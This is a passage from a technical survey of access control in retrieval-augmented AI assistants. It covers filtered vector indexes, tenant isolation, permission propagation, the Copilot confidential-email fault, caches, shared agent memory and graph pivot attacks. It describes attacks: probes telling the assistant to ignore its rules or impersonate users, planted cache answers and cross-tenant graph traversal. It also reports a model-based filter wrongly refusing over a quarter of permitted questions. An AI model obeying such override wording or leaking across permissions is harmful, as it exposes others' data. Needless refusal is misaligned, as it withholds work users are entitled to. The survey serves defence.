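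Operators of large systems therefore want to filter within an approximate index, but the common graph indexes handle this badly. An HNSW search moves along links from chunk to chunk towards the best match. If each chunk links to 16 others, and a customer's search may visit only the one chunk in ten that the customer is permitted to read, spread at random, then on average 1.6 of the 16 links are usable, and nearly a fifth of the chunks have no usable link at all. The permitted chunks split into disconnected groups, and a search that starts in one group can't reach a better match in another. Jin and colleagues call this connectivity breakdown. Letting the search pass through forbidden chunks without returning them keeps the graph connected, but then about nine in ten comparisons are with chunks that the customer may not read.

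ACORN, a research index built on HNSW, gives each chunk extra links so that enough survive the filter. If a chunk needs m permitted neighbours and the filter passes a share s of the collection, the chunk needs roughly m/s links. To keep 16 usable links, a chunk would need 160 for the customer, who may see 10% of the collection, and 1,600 for a reader who may see 1%. Jin and colleagues explain that ACORN saves space by dropping links to chunks it can still reach in two steps, and that it scans the permitted chunks instead when the graph would become too dense. In the benchmark *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), ACORN typically stayed fast over a broad range of recall, while post-filtering slowed down more quickly as filters became narrower.

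Partition-based indexes avoid broken paths. They group the vectors into clusters, compare the question with the centre of each cluster, and scan the vectors in the nearest clusters. If the filter removes 90% of the vectors, the search can still reach every cluster, but each keeps only a tenth of its vectors on average, so the search has to visit many more clusters to collect five permitted chunks.

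Jin and colleagues fix this by varying the size of the clusters. Their index divides the collection into a tree of clusters and smaller clusters within them. Each label, such as "customer", gets its own version of the tree, which goes down to small clusters where permitted vectors are plentiful. Where they are rare, it stops early and keeps a short list of the permitted vectors in the whole region. The lists hold identifiers rather than copies of the vectors. The researchers intend the index to run beside a graph index, which is faster for broad filters. In their tests, adding it made narrow queries up to 20.9 times faster than scanning the permitted vectors, but increased building time by 5.5% and memory use by 4.3%. They compared it with ACORN on filters that passed between 0.1% and 20% of the vectors, a range that includes the customer's 10%.

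Most companies will use whatever filtering their database offers, and it can work quite differently from one database to another. Amanbayev and colleagues tested Milvus, pgvector and the search library FAISS on text about films. Milvus had the steadiest recall, because it switches to an exact scan when a filter is narrow. Pgvector's planner, the component that chooses how to run each query, often picked the approximate index when an exact scan would have found everything in about the same time. If a customer's answer is missing information, a company using pgvector should check which plan the database chose before assuming the problem is in the documents or the model.

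### Copying only the chunks that save the most time

A company can compromise between one index for everyone and one for each role. HoneyBee, the system by Zhong and colleagues, starts with a single index and repeatedly splits the largest one until it reaches a storage limit set by the administrator. Each split moves out the role whose move saves the most search time per extra chunk stored. If an index still contains chunks a user isn't allowed to see, a filter excludes them.

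When permissions followed a company hierarchy, HoneyBee answered queries up to six times faster than post-filtering at the same recall of about 95%, using 1.4 times the storage. When the researchers assigned permissions at random, HoneyBee was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the storage, because there were no natural groups of documents to separate. Both experiments used synthetic permissions, so a company's gain will depend on how orderly its own permissions are.

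HoneyBee keeps everything a role may read in one index. Han and colleagues drop that restriction and divide the collection into blocks of chunks that share exactly the same set of permitted roles, then copy or merge blocks within a storage limit. Copying a block takes extra storage, while merging two blocks takes none but may make some roles' searches go through chunks those roles aren't allowed to read.

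The method also changes the order of the search. It first searches the indexes that contain only permitted chunks and notes how close the k-th best result is to the query. It then searches the mixed indexes, going deep only if they seem to hold something closer. Deep searches of mixed indexes take a lot of computation. If one chunk in ten is permitted, a queue of 50 candidates has to grow to 500 to keep the same recall. In the paper's own tests, EffVeda, the faster version of the method, answered single-role queries 8 to 33 times faster than HoneyBee.

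Han and colleagues found that a shared index with post-filtering still uses fewer resources for readers who may see most of the collection. The example company could therefore give customers their own index of 10,000 chunks and have everybody else search the shared index of 100,000 with a filter. It would then store 110,000 chunks instead of 240,000. Customers would no longer run short of results, and partners would do so about 1% of the time with 25 candidates, if permission and relevance are independent. For questions where they aren't, the system can search again with more candidates whenever too few pass the filter.

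### A test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing tested whether a filter keeps tenants apart and how much time it takes. They made up three tenants, called finance, engineering and legal, and gave each 100 documents of about 512 tokens (words or parts of words) on partly overlapping subjects. They ran four configurations, turning the filter on or off and having either the user's application or the server call the search and the model. Each configuration received 300 legitimate questions and 300 probes in which one tenant's user asked for another's documents. A probe counted as a leak if it returned even one chunk that the user wasn't allowed to see.

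The filter reduced the share of probes that leaked from 98–100% to zero. Without it, a leak doesn't require a clever attacker, because engineering documents are the best match for a question about engineering documents. Another 90 probes used manipulative wording, such as telling the system to ignore its rules or claiming to be somebody else. Without the filter, 80% of these returned other tenants' data when the application was in charge and 62% when the server was. With the filter, none did, because it never interprets the wording of the question.

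The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the login server took about 14 of these, finding the tenant's document store about 5, and evaluating the policy less than one. Generating an answer took between 3 and 7 seconds through OpenAI's service and about 450 milliseconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware, so a user wouldn't notice the filter's delay. Complete runs through OpenAI's service were slightly faster with the filter than without it, because the service's response times varied by far more than 19 milliseconds.

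In a separate test with artificial vectors, the filter also raised the share of relevant chunks among the top five results from 20% to 43%, because other tenants' documents no longer took up places.

Recall fell much more when the filter ran after the search. Arceo and Narsing tested this with sqlite-vec, a small database extension that couldn't filter during the search. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed and measured how many of the right chunks remained after filtering.

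| Chunks in the collection | Recall in the top five after post-filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

The system let no forbidden chunk through at any size, but at 50,000 chunks it found almost nothing. Each recall figure is exactly 100 divided by the number of chunks. Recall would fall this way if one tenant's documents stayed the same in number while everyone else's multiplied. The example company does better because its customers may read 10% of the collection. If that share holds as the collection grows, an average of 2.5 out of 25 candidates will still be ones a customer may read. A software firm that keeps 500 equal-sized customers' files in one index is much closer to the bottom row, since each customer owns only 0.2% of the chunks.

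Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, naming pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus, and say these keep perfect recall at any size. That is true of exact scans but too optimistic for approximate indexes, since Amanbayev and colleagues saw pgvector choose approximate searches where only an exact one would have achieved perfect recall.

The security result is convincing for the case they tested, but that case was easy. Both researchers work at Red Hat and tested their own implementation, in an open-source framework called OGX. Their tenants shared no documents, so the policy never had to handle overlapping levels or a person with several roles, and 300 probes could miss a rare leak. Their broader claim, that nothing leaks whatever users ask, is an argument from four assumptions:

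- The login system connects each access token to the right tenant.
- Each document receives its owner when it enters the system, and nobody can change that record later.
- The language model may reveal anything in its prompt, so the filter has to act before the system builds the prompt.
- The vector database correctly applies the filters it receives.

The third makes the design more cautious, but the other three can fail. When a partner firm shares one login with a subcontractor, the token no longer identifies a single organisation. An unchangeable record of ownership suits tenants better than it suits trust levels, because a product manual may change from staff-only to public on launch day.

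The researchers also say their claim doesn't cover an attacker who has taken over the server process, an insider with access to the infrastructure, attempts to copy the model through its answers, or what the model learned in training. It excludes side channels too, such as working out what the system holds from how long it takes to respond.

### Why the filter belongs on the server

In Arceo and Narsing's test, the filter stopped every leak whether the user's application or the server controlled it. But the application in the test behaved as intended, and the two arrangements don't protect equally against one that has been tampered with. Suppose the example company's customer app sends each question with a field that reads "level: customer", and the search service accepts it without checking. A customer with the right skills could edit the request to read "level: finance". She could also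 skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one, if the service offers one. Either way, the leak rate would return to that of the unfiltered system.

When the filter runs on the server, the customer controls what she asks but not how the system searches. The server takes her trust level from her verified login and ignores any level the app sends. It should also pass her permissions to each tool the assistant uses. Otherwise a tool would act with the assistant's broad authority, like Hardy's compiler.

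Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search describes two methods, which differ in whether the application or the search service verifies the reader's identity. In the older method, the application sends the reader's identity as a string, and the service returns only documents with a matching string. The service doesn't verify that the string belongs to the person asking, so the application has to run where users can't tamper with it. In the newer method, a preview feature in the August 2026 version, the application forwards the reader's login token. The service checks the token and compares the user and groups in it with the permissions stored in the index. A bug in the application is then less likely to give a reader someone else's access, but the stored permissions are only as current as the last synchronisation.

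Running everything on the server makes the system slower. In Arceo and Narsing's test with the filter on, the median answer took 6.4 seconds when the server ran everything and 3.4 seconds when the application controlled the process. With 25 requests at a time, the server arrangement handled 2.6 requests a second and the application arrangement handled 4.2. These times are for complete answers, and showing the text as the model writes it would make the wait seem shorter. Arceo and Narsing expect many companies to mix the two, keeping permissions, conversation records and audit logs on the server and the rest of the assistant's logic in the application. They consider it reasonable to leave control with the application if every tenant is trusted.

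### Asking a language model to decide

Every design so far depends on labels that a program can compare. A company with years of unlabelled documents may prefer to describe its roles in ordinary language and let a model judge each request. *LLMAC* (2026) argues that a language model can combine roles, attributes and document owners' choices in one decision layer and explain its decisions in plain language.

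*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to filter both before and after the search. The model first reads the question and a description of each role, then picks the roles in which someone might reasonably ask it. If the reader's role isn't among them, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise it adds the role to the search query, retrieves documents and writes an answer. A separate model checks the answer against the documents, and the first model then judges whether this reader may see it. To change a role, an administrator rewrites its description. The classifiers in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) instead learn the roles in training. Lorenzo and colleagues object that such models need labelled examples and frequent retraining.

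The ARBITER test used the rules of *Dungeons & Dragons*, where each character class can cast only certain spells. The collection held 603 spell descriptions. The system should have refused 261 of the 389 questions because the spell didn't belong to the user's class. With its best model, ARBITER decided correctly 85% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its refusals that were right with the share of forbidden questions it refused, was 89%. A static filter that compared the user's class with the labels on each spell decided correctly 91% of the time and had an F1 score of 93%.

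These totals understate ARBITER's disadvantage, which was almost entirely in leaks. ARBITER refused 91% of the forbidden questions and the static filter refused 98%, so about 23 got past ARBITER and about 5 got past the filter. Both wrongly refused a little over 30 of the 128 permitted questions.

The static filter should also do better on a company's own files than it did here. Lorenzo and colleagues explain that it lost points when the search found no sufficiently similar document, and when the model answered questions about the game from its training data. The spells are public, so the model could describe one without receiving the text, but it could describe much less of a restructuring plan that was not in its training data.

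Another weakness of ARBITER's first check is that it evaluates the question before the system has selected the documents to answer it. An employee might reasonably ask, "What will my team be working on next year?" If the best match is the restructuring plan, only the check on the finished answer can stop the leak, and by then the plan is already in the model's prompt. An exact filter tests each chunk separately, so it can drop the plan and keep the team's public roadmap.

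Models also make mistakes when given precise rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) tested this with questions about databases. Each user had one of four roles, each with a list of tables and columns it could read. On the harder of two sets of databases, GPT-4o-mini failed to refuse 24% of forbidden requests when it judged the request and wrote the database query in one step. Judging the request in a separate model call reduced this to 5%, but nearly a quarter of the refusals were then of permitted requests. Adding worked examples to the prompts raised the share it failed to refuse to 38%. All the systems became less reliable as the policies grew longer. The paper also describes results from *OrgAccess* (Sanyal, Maharana et al., 2025), a benchmark based on invented company hierarchies, where even GPT-4.1 struggled when several permission rules applied at once.

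The models in these tests were small or are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. However, Klisura and colleagues determined the correct decisions with an ordinary program that compared each query with the role's list, so that program is always right by construction. Arceo and Narsing's policy check, which works in a similar way, took less than a millisecond. Lorenzo and colleagues didn't measure ARBITER's speed, but it calls a model several times for each question. They acknowledge that it may be too slow for live use and too error-prone for classified documents or heavily regulated finance. Once a company's permissions are in a form that a program can read, the company gains little by asking a model to interpret them.

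A model is more useful where labels are missing or doubtful. It can suggest a label for each old document, which a person then confirms and the exact filter applies. A company can also let a model withhold material but never release it, so that a chunk enters the prompt only if the exact rule permits it and the model doesn't block it. A reader who persuades the model then still gets only what the rule allows. The drawback is that the model will sometimes refuse unnecessarily. If it did so as often as in ARBITER's test, readers would lose more than a quarter of the answers they were entitled to.

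## Keeping permissions attached to copies, graphs, summaries and caches

A retrieval system searches copies of documents, so its filter can check a reader only against the labels on those copies. For example, a spreadsheet and its access list may stay in a document store such as Microsoft SharePoint, while the index holds chunks of the spreadsheet. The system may then use those chunks to make summaries, graph links, cached answers and memories. None of this derived data, including the chunks, has an access list until someone builds a way to attach one.

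### From a SharePoint folder to a chunk

A SharePoint file often has no access list of its own. It inherits permissions from its folder, the folder from its library and the library from its site, unless somebody has set separate permissions at one of these levels. Suppose the example company opens its finance site to the finance group, but gives the "Audit" folder its own list, which names the finance group and an outside auditor. The auditor can open any spreadsheet in that folder, although the file itself contains no record of that access.

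The indexer, the program that copies documents into the search index, therefore has to read permissions at every level. Microsoft's indexer for Azure AI Search collects the user and group identifiers at each level from site to file and computes the list that applies to each file.

The names on that list must match the names the search service receives when somebody logs in. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline that its engineers built for a customer with highly sensitive files. The pipeline converts every person and group to a permanent identifier from Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service. Email addresses are a poor substitute because they can change, and a company may give an old address to somebody else.

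When a document is shared with a group, it's usually easier to store the group's identifier on each chunk and look up the reader's groups when she asks a question. If the indexer stored each member's identifier instead, every new hire in finance would change the label on every finance chunk. The lookup has to handle nested groups, since an employee may belong to finance only because she belongs to treasury, a group within it.

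Finally, the indexer copies the access list onto every chunk, because the search returns chunks and tests each one separately. According to Microsoft, a chunk without its access list can't reach the people entitled to it. Omitting the list therefore makes answers worse. Microsoft also warns that the service doesn't filter references to a chunk that lacks its sensitivity label. That omission can leak a document, and a test that looks only for missing results wouldn't catch it.

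Some permissions aren't copied with the documents. In the preview version of May 2026, Azure AI Search doesn't support guests from outside the organisation, so the auditor can open the spreadsheet in SharePoint but can't find it through the assistant. It also ignores links that open a file to everyone in the company, which may help where people have overshared. But it ignores SharePoint's information management policies too, so any access restrictions they set in SharePoint don't apply to the search.

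The indexer needs broad access, which makes it another possible confused deputy. Microsoft's engineers warn against the common practice of letting it read every site in the organisation. They used a permission that covers only the sites an administrator has granted by name, so anybody who took over their indexer would get access only to those sites.

### Copied permissions or a live check

Copying permissions at indexing time makes searches fast because the filter needs nothing outside the index. But the copy can go out of date as soon as indexing finishes. A system can avoid this by checking permissions at query time instead.

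OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, stores permissions as relationships, such as "Beth is a viewer of the engineering folder", and derives further permissions from them. It supports two ways of checking permissions at query time. With post-filtering, the retrieval system searches first and then sends the results to OpenFGA to be checked in one batch. In the documentation's example, a search for a user called Carl finds three documents, and only the roadmap passes the check. With pre-filtering, the system first gets a list from OpenFGA of all the documents Carl may view and then searches only those. OpenFGA recommends pre-filtering for people with access to relatively few documents.

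For post-filtering, OpenFGA suggests fetching two or three times as many candidates as the answer needs. That is enough for the example company's employees but far too few for its customers, who are allowed to read only 10% of the chunks.

A check at query time is only as current as the permissions it uses. If the company's own application writes each change straight into OpenFGA, the next query uses the new permissions. If the documents live in SharePoint or Google Drive, a separate process has to copy their permissions into OpenFGA, and that copy can be stale too. A stale copy is still easier to correct than labels on chunks. When Beth leaves the engineering team, deleting one relationship removes her access to everything she could view through the folder.

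When a file has its own permissions list, the Azure AI Search indexer picks up changes to that list on its next successful run. It doesn't automatically pick up permission changes to a folder, library or site that files inherit from, so an administrator has to request a resynchronisation.

This matters for the folder of 300 finance chunks that somebody in the example company shared with all staff. Suppose the company discovers the mistake and corrects the folder's permissions. SharePoint then blocks employees from the folder, so the people who corrected it have good reason to think the problem is fixed. But the assistant still uses the old permissions, and routine indexer runs update them only for files that somebody edits.

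Microsoft recommends that companies that need SharePoint's full permission model query SharePoint directly instead of copying its contents. This keeps permissions and labels in one place, but every search then depends on SharePoint being available.

AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes how Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, combines both methods. Bedrock first filters on the permissions it copied during the last crawl, then checks in SharePoint whether the reader still has access to each candidate document. The second check typically reflects a permission change in SharePoint within about two minutes.

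The live check can remove a document but can't add one. If an employee gained access to a folder this morning, the copied list still excludes its files from the candidates, so the system never checks their permissions in SharePoint.

| Design | When a revocation takes effect | When a new permission takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions copied onto each chunk | After the next refresh | After the next refresh |
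| Unfiltered search, then a live check at the source | At the next question | At the next question |
| Filter on copied permissions, then a live check | Within about two minutes on Bedrock | After the next refresh |

The combined design is probably the best choice for most companies, because a delay in revoking access can cause a breach, while a delay in granting it is an annoyance. But if the certificate Bedrock uses to contact SharePoint expires, Bedrock drops every document without reporting an error, so the assistant appears to have no information. Azure AI Search returns an error when its permission check fails, so the company at least knows where to look.

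AWS also warns that Bedrock doesn't verify who the reader is. It applies the permissions of whatever email address the application supplies, so the application has to take that address from a verified login.

### How long a revoked permission lasts

Suppose the company revokes 240 permissions a day, spread evenly, and refreshes its index every hour. That is 10 revocations an hour. Some happen just after a refresh and wait almost an hour, others just before one and wait almost no time, so the average wait is half an hour. The number of revoked permissions that the system still honours at a typical moment is

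10 per hour × ½ hour = 5.

The count rises from zero just after a refresh to ten just before the next. With a daily refresh, the average would be 10 × 12 = 120. If each revocation took two minutes to take effect, as on Bedrock, the average would be about 0.33.

Real revocations cluster, and if all 240 fall within an eight-hour working day, they arrive at 30 an hour. An hourly refresh then leaves an average of 15 revoked permissions in force during working hours. The formula also leaves out the time the refresh takes, and it doesn't cover folder changes that the indexer never detects, after which the old permissions can stay in force indefinitely.

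Five revoked permissions lead to a leak only if somebody asks a question that the documents answer. But the people who have just lost permissions include employees the company has dismissed, who may have a reason to search quickly. The company should disable their logins first, which stops every new search however old the index is.

An employee who changes teams keeps her login, so the company has to control her access through groups. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* states that the service fetches a reader's group memberships when she makes a query, so removing her from the finance group should take effect without a refresh. However, Microsoft's overview of the same product lists group membership among the changes that take effect only after synchronisation. A company can check which is right for its own setup by removing a test account from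 a group and repeating a search.

To shorten the delay for selected material, Microsoft's engineers suggest using SharePoint notifications to trigger a new copy when permissions change, and refreshing highly regulated data more often. Their customer accepted a delay with a known limit. An hour may well be reasonable for product plans but is probably too long for a disciplinary file.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

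Even current labels have no effect if a program fails to check them. Companies could set a policy telling Copilot not to process any email or document labelled "Confidential", but a fault that Microsoft tracked as CW1226324 let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders.

According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. The fault therefore lasted at least two weeks after the first report. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices omitted the defect's start date, the number of organisations affected and the number of emails Copilot processed.

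Microsoft told ITPro that the Copilot bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It also said its data protection policies "remained intact", which is harder to accept at face value because Copilot had ignored companies' policies for two folders.

The labels in this case were correct and attached to the emails, but one route to the emails didn't enforce them. Office365ITPros pointed out that confidential mail routinely ends up in Sent Items, so a test there would have been easy. A company can run the same test by putting a labelled document with an invented project name in every place its assistant searches, then asking it about the project.

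### What derived data inherits

Once Copilot has summarised a confidential email, the summary is a new piece of text that somebody can paste anywhere. The system needs a rule for what label such text should carry. If it makes text y from documents d₁ to dₙ, the safe rule is

sensitivity(y) = max(sensitivity(d₁), …, sensitivity(dₙ)), and

integrity(y) = min(integrity(d₁), …, integrity(dₙ)).

An item derived from several sources takes the sensitivity label of its most secret source and the integrity label of its least reliable one. This follows from Bell's ban on writing down and Biba's low-water mark policy. For example, a summary of a public price list, a staff memo and a customer's ticket is labelled "staff" for sensitivity and "customer-written" for integrity. The summary also keeps the need-to-know categories of all its sources, so if one source is marked "Project Heron", the summary is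 too.

Many permissions aren't ranked from lowest to highest, so derived text can't always take the highest level among its sources. The more general rule is that a reader may see derived text only if she may read every document behind it. In the hospital example, somebody who holds both the clinical and billing roles can read every source and should be able to read a summary of them, even though no single role is permitted to read both kinds of record. To apply this rule, the system has to store the list of sources with the derived text.

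That list should include every chunk in the prompt, whether or not the answer cites it, because an uncited draft budget can still influence a sentence about next year's prices.

Summarising a document does not reliably make it safe to share. A good summary of the restructuring plan, for example, would mention the redundancies first. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested summarisation as a defence against users who try to extract private data. Summarisation reduced leakage when the attacker was looking for any private data, but it could increase leakage when the attacker wanted something specific, because the summary kept or emphasised the sensitive details.

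Microsoft applies half of this rule in Copilot. When Copilot creates a document from several labelled files, the result takes the highest-priority label among them. An inherited label can replace a lower-priority label that a person chose, but never a higher-priority one. If Copilot can't apply the label, for example because the destination is read-only, it doesn't add the text.

What Copilot creates in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook inherits sensitivity labels from its source files, except when the files' owners set their own encryption permissions. What it creates from Teams meetings and chats doesn't inherit their labels. Microsoft planned to add inheritance for meeting transcripts, recordings and notes starting in May 2026, and administrators have to switch it on. The labels record only sensitivity, so a report that Copilot drafts from customers' complaints has no mark showing that customers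 supplied the facts.

Companies that build their own agents have to set their own labeling rule. According to Microsoft's guidance for agents, without a stated requirement each development team makes its own choice, and different agents may label the same summary differently.

The drawback of the strict rule is that labels can only become more restrictive and less trusted. If the example company summarised its entire collection every week, the summary would be restricted to the finance level and have the reliability of a customer's ticket. Few people could read it, and nobody should rely on it. It is better to make a separate summary for each level, using only the chunks that users at that level may read. A person, but not the model, can also approve a summary for wider release.

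### Answers cached for similar questions

Running a language model costs money, so some systems save answers and reuse them. A semantic cache stores each answer with the vector of its question. When a new question's vector is close enough to a stored one, the system returns the stored answer without searching the documents or running the model.

A semantic cache returns a stored answer without running the authorisation filter. Suppose the finance director asks, "What will we charge next year?" and the system answers from the draft budget. An hour later, a customer asks, "What will you charge next year?" The vectors for the two questions are nearly identical, so a shared cache gives the customer the budget figures. This happens even though every chunk in the index is labelled correctly, because the system doesn't check the labels when it answers from the cache.

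Checking the stored list of sources before reusing an answer prevents this leak, but users may still get incomplete answers. If the customer had asked first, the finance director would get an answer made only from public documents, without the restricted information she is entitled to see. The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each set of permissions. This works well for four trust levels but badly for a hospital where each physician may read only her own patients' notes, since hardly any two people could share an answer.

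A cached answer can also outlast the permission behind it. If the cache keeps answers for a day without rechecking their sources, a revocation can take effect up to 24 hours later than it does in the index. The cache can also keep serving content from a deleted document. Even a cache that never shows users text they aren't allowed to see may leak information through response times, because stored answers arrive faster than new ones.

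Low-trust users can also use a shared cache to attack others. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) treats a question's vector as a fuzzy fingerprint. A cache saves money by letting many different questions match, but a secure fingerprint would make two matching questions hard to find. An attacker can therefore write a question that matches another user's, so that the other user receives the attacker's stored answer. The attack worked both on answers and on agents' choice of tools. Giving each trust level its own cache would stop a customer from planting an answer for the finance director, but not for another customer.

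### Conversations and shared memory

A conversation builds up derived data with every turn. If the finance director asks about the budget and then says, "Now write to our partners about the new prices," the model drafts the letter with the budget still in its prompt. Under the inheritance rule, the conversation takes the strictest sensitivity of anything retrieved so far, so the system should refuse to release the letter unless she starts a new conversation at partner level.

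The integrity label drops in the same way. Once the assistant has read a customer's ticket, everything it writes in that conversation depends partly on the customer's claims. If an employee then asks it to update the returns policy, the system should require approval from someone who has checked the facts.

Stored conversations need labels too, because people share them and assistants may search them later. *Microsoft's Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that labels don't apply directly to prompts or responses, so a company that indexes its employees' old conversations may find no labels to copy. If it indexes them without labels, a junior employee's search could return a confidential discussion of redundancies.

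Memory extends the same problem beyond a single conversation. Agents, which are assistants that can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, often save notes for later. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a model in which the agent or the program running it can write an entry, and a later search adds some of the entries to a new prompt. A note might read, "The Leeds office closes in March," with no file name or label. If several people share the memory, the next employee who asks about Leeds will learn of the closure.

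*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) cites earlier research in which ordinary use, without any attacker, was enough to contaminate what agents share between users.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests of one shared memory, including 164 probes for entries outside the requesting agent's scope, all of which should have returned nothing. Semantic search returned forbidden entries in 44% of these probes. Requesting an entry by its identifier, with a key valid for the whole tenant, returned it every time. The search also missed 4 of the 28 entries it should have found.

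The same memory traced the full history of entries through 50 chains of four steps and identified the writer correctly each time. So the system recorded where its entries came from but didn't use that information to stop the wrong agent from reading them, much as Copilot failed to act on the labels in Sent Items.

Newer designs try to build the check into the search. *AIM* (2026) enforces access at the memory's index, so that other users' searches can't reach an entry marked private. This works only if the entry is marked correctly, and *AIM* notes that no existing benchmark tests how well systems tell private memories from shared ones. In many cases, the system can avoid making that judgment by deriving an entry's label from the labels of its sources, which doesn't require interpreting the text.

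*MAP-Graph* (2026) records where each memory came from and what the agents later made from it. It then checks separately whether a memory is relevant and whether the agent may use it for the action at hand. The links from each memory to what was made from it should also help with revocation. If somebody restricts a document, the system can follow these links to every note that depends on it. Without them, the company would have to search the memory for anything that resembles the document.

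### How a permitted chunk leads to a forbidden one

Some retrieval systems also build a knowledge graph, a network of the people, companies, projects and other entities that the documents mention. The graph helps answer questions that require information from several documents. A hybrid system first finds chunks by similarity, then follows links from those chunks to the entities they mention, and from those entities to other chunks that mention them.

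*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) studies what happens when a system checks permissions during the initial search but not when it follows links in the graph. Suppose an engineer at one company asks what a login service depends on. The search returns her own company's documents, one of which mentions a supplier called CloudCorp. The system then follows the graph from CloudCorp to another company's confidential report on a security incident, which also mentions CloudCorp. The graph software can read everything, so it acts as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of a user who lacks it.

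Thornton invented 1,000 documents for four tenants, covering engineering, finance, personnel and security, with four sensitivity levels. The graph built from them had about 2,000 chunks, 785 entities and 15,514 links. The system retrieved ten chunks by similarity, followed links for up to two steps and collected at most 100 further items. Thornton asked 500 questions as an engineer with the second-lowest clearance and counted the items in the prompt that belonged to another tenant or exceeded that clearance.

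With similarity search alone, the filter let no forbidden items through. With the graph, 95.4% of the 350 ordinary questions brought in forbidden items, an average of 16 out of 110. Leaks were about as common, at 94.7%, among the 150 questions designed to cause them. Every leak took two steps, from chunk to entity to chunk.

Thornton repeated the test on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, treating each department as a separate tenant, and on 887 sections of annual reports from 20 companies, treating each industry as a separate tenant.

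| Collection | Questions that brought in forbidden items | Average forbidden items per question | Questions that did so after rechecking permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents | 95.4% | 16.0 | 0% |
| Enron emails | 69.5% | 7.1 | 0% |
| Annual reports | 8.5% | 0.4 | 0% |

Thornton attributes the differences to how many entities the tenants share, but the evidence for this is mixed. Raising the number of deliberately shared entities in the invented documents from 0 to 40 increased the amount of leaked material by 60%, but the share of questions that leaked stayed between 93% and 95%. Dates, sums of money and general terms connected the tenants anyway, so a company can't make its graph safe by removing a few well-known suppliers. A stronger encoder raised the leak rate on ordinary questions to 99.4%, because it found more relevant chunks that mentioned more entities.

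The counts include another tenant's public documents, and 92% of the Enron emails were labeled public. Enron's real departments may have been free to read much of what the test counts as forbidden. The experiment shows that the graph crosses tenant boundaries, but how much harm this does depends on what the other tenant's documents contain.

The remedy is to check tenant and clearance again for every item that the graph returns. This reduced leaks to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. If the labels are right, zero is the only possible result, because the check removes exactly the items that the test counts as leaks. The study does establish that the graph needs its own check, however good the filter on the first search is.

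Rechecking also removed useful material, cutting the average number of permitted items from 94 to 56. The check rejects anything without a tenant label, and entities have none because they belong to no single tenant. Thornton proposes labelling each entity with every tenant whose documents mention it. Any of those tenants could then see the entity, and the system would still check each chunk reached through it. This refinement has not yet been tested.

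The inheritance rule exposes a weakness in this proposal. The system gives the model an entity's name, its type and its three main relations. One tenant's documents may say that CloudCorp is a supplier, and another's that it is under investigation. If both tenants can see the entity, the first may learn about the investigation without receiving any forbidden chunks. This is more worrying because Liu and colleagues found that graph systems leak less of the original text than ordinary ones but more about entities and their relationships.

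Each relation should therefore carry the labels of the text it came from. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) similarly attributes relations to the writers of their source text, and it gives a rough idea of how much computation a separate view for each party requires. On ten graphs made from conversations, regrouping the entities for one party took about five milliseconds. But most of the resulting groups were new, and summarising them took about 46 calls to a large model for each party. At that rate, four trust levels would be practical, but a separate view for every employee probably would not.

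All of this depends on correct labels. Thornton changed the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of the graph's items at random and still measured no leaks, because the tenant labels stayed intact and are enough to block other tenants' documents. The paper doesn't specify whether it counted leaks using the original or the altered labels, which matters for confidential documents within the engineer's own tenant.

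The result is little reassurance for the example company, because its four levels all belong to one organisation and it has no second label to check when a level is wrong. If 5% of its finance chunks had the wrong level, those 500 chunks would pass the check for every employee, both in the first search and in the graph.

Thornton also tested attackers who forged the tenant label on up to 10% of the items they had added, and again found no leaks. Forged labels don't give the attacker access to anyone else's documents, but they let the other tenant's users retrieve the attacker's text, which the test didn't count as a failure. Thornton therefore recommends that the system assign these labels when a document arrives, without input from the uploader.

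## What restricted users can still learn about withheld documents

Correct labels and a working filter keep a restricted chunk's text out of the prompt. The chunk can still affect what the user observes, including the number and order of results and how long the answer takes. Some companies also let people ask questions about documents they aren't allowed to open, which gives them a more direct way to learn the contents.

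### Whether to say that something is missing

Suppose a customer asks the example company's assistant whether the company's gas valve has ever injured anyone. Three staff documents mention injuries, but the public documents don't. The filter works as intended and gives the model only the public documents, so the model confidently tells the customer that there have been no injuries, which is false.

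*Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways to handle a database query that exceeds the user's permissions. Under the Truman model, the system silently rewrites the query to cover only what the user may see. Under the non-Truman model, it rejects the query. Both names come from *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his world is a stage set.

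*Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model* (Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the difference with a student, Alice, who may see only her own grades. If she asks for the highest grade in her databases course, a Truman system returns her own highest grade, so she may think she is the best in the class. A non-Truman system refuses to answer.

A retrieval system that searches only D(r), the chunks that role r may read, follows the Truman model. This often suits the user. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides, a doctor asks for patients with flu, and the system rewrites her query to list only those she treats, which is probably the list she wanted. If the system rewrote a count of all patients the same way, she could mistake her own total for the hospital's.

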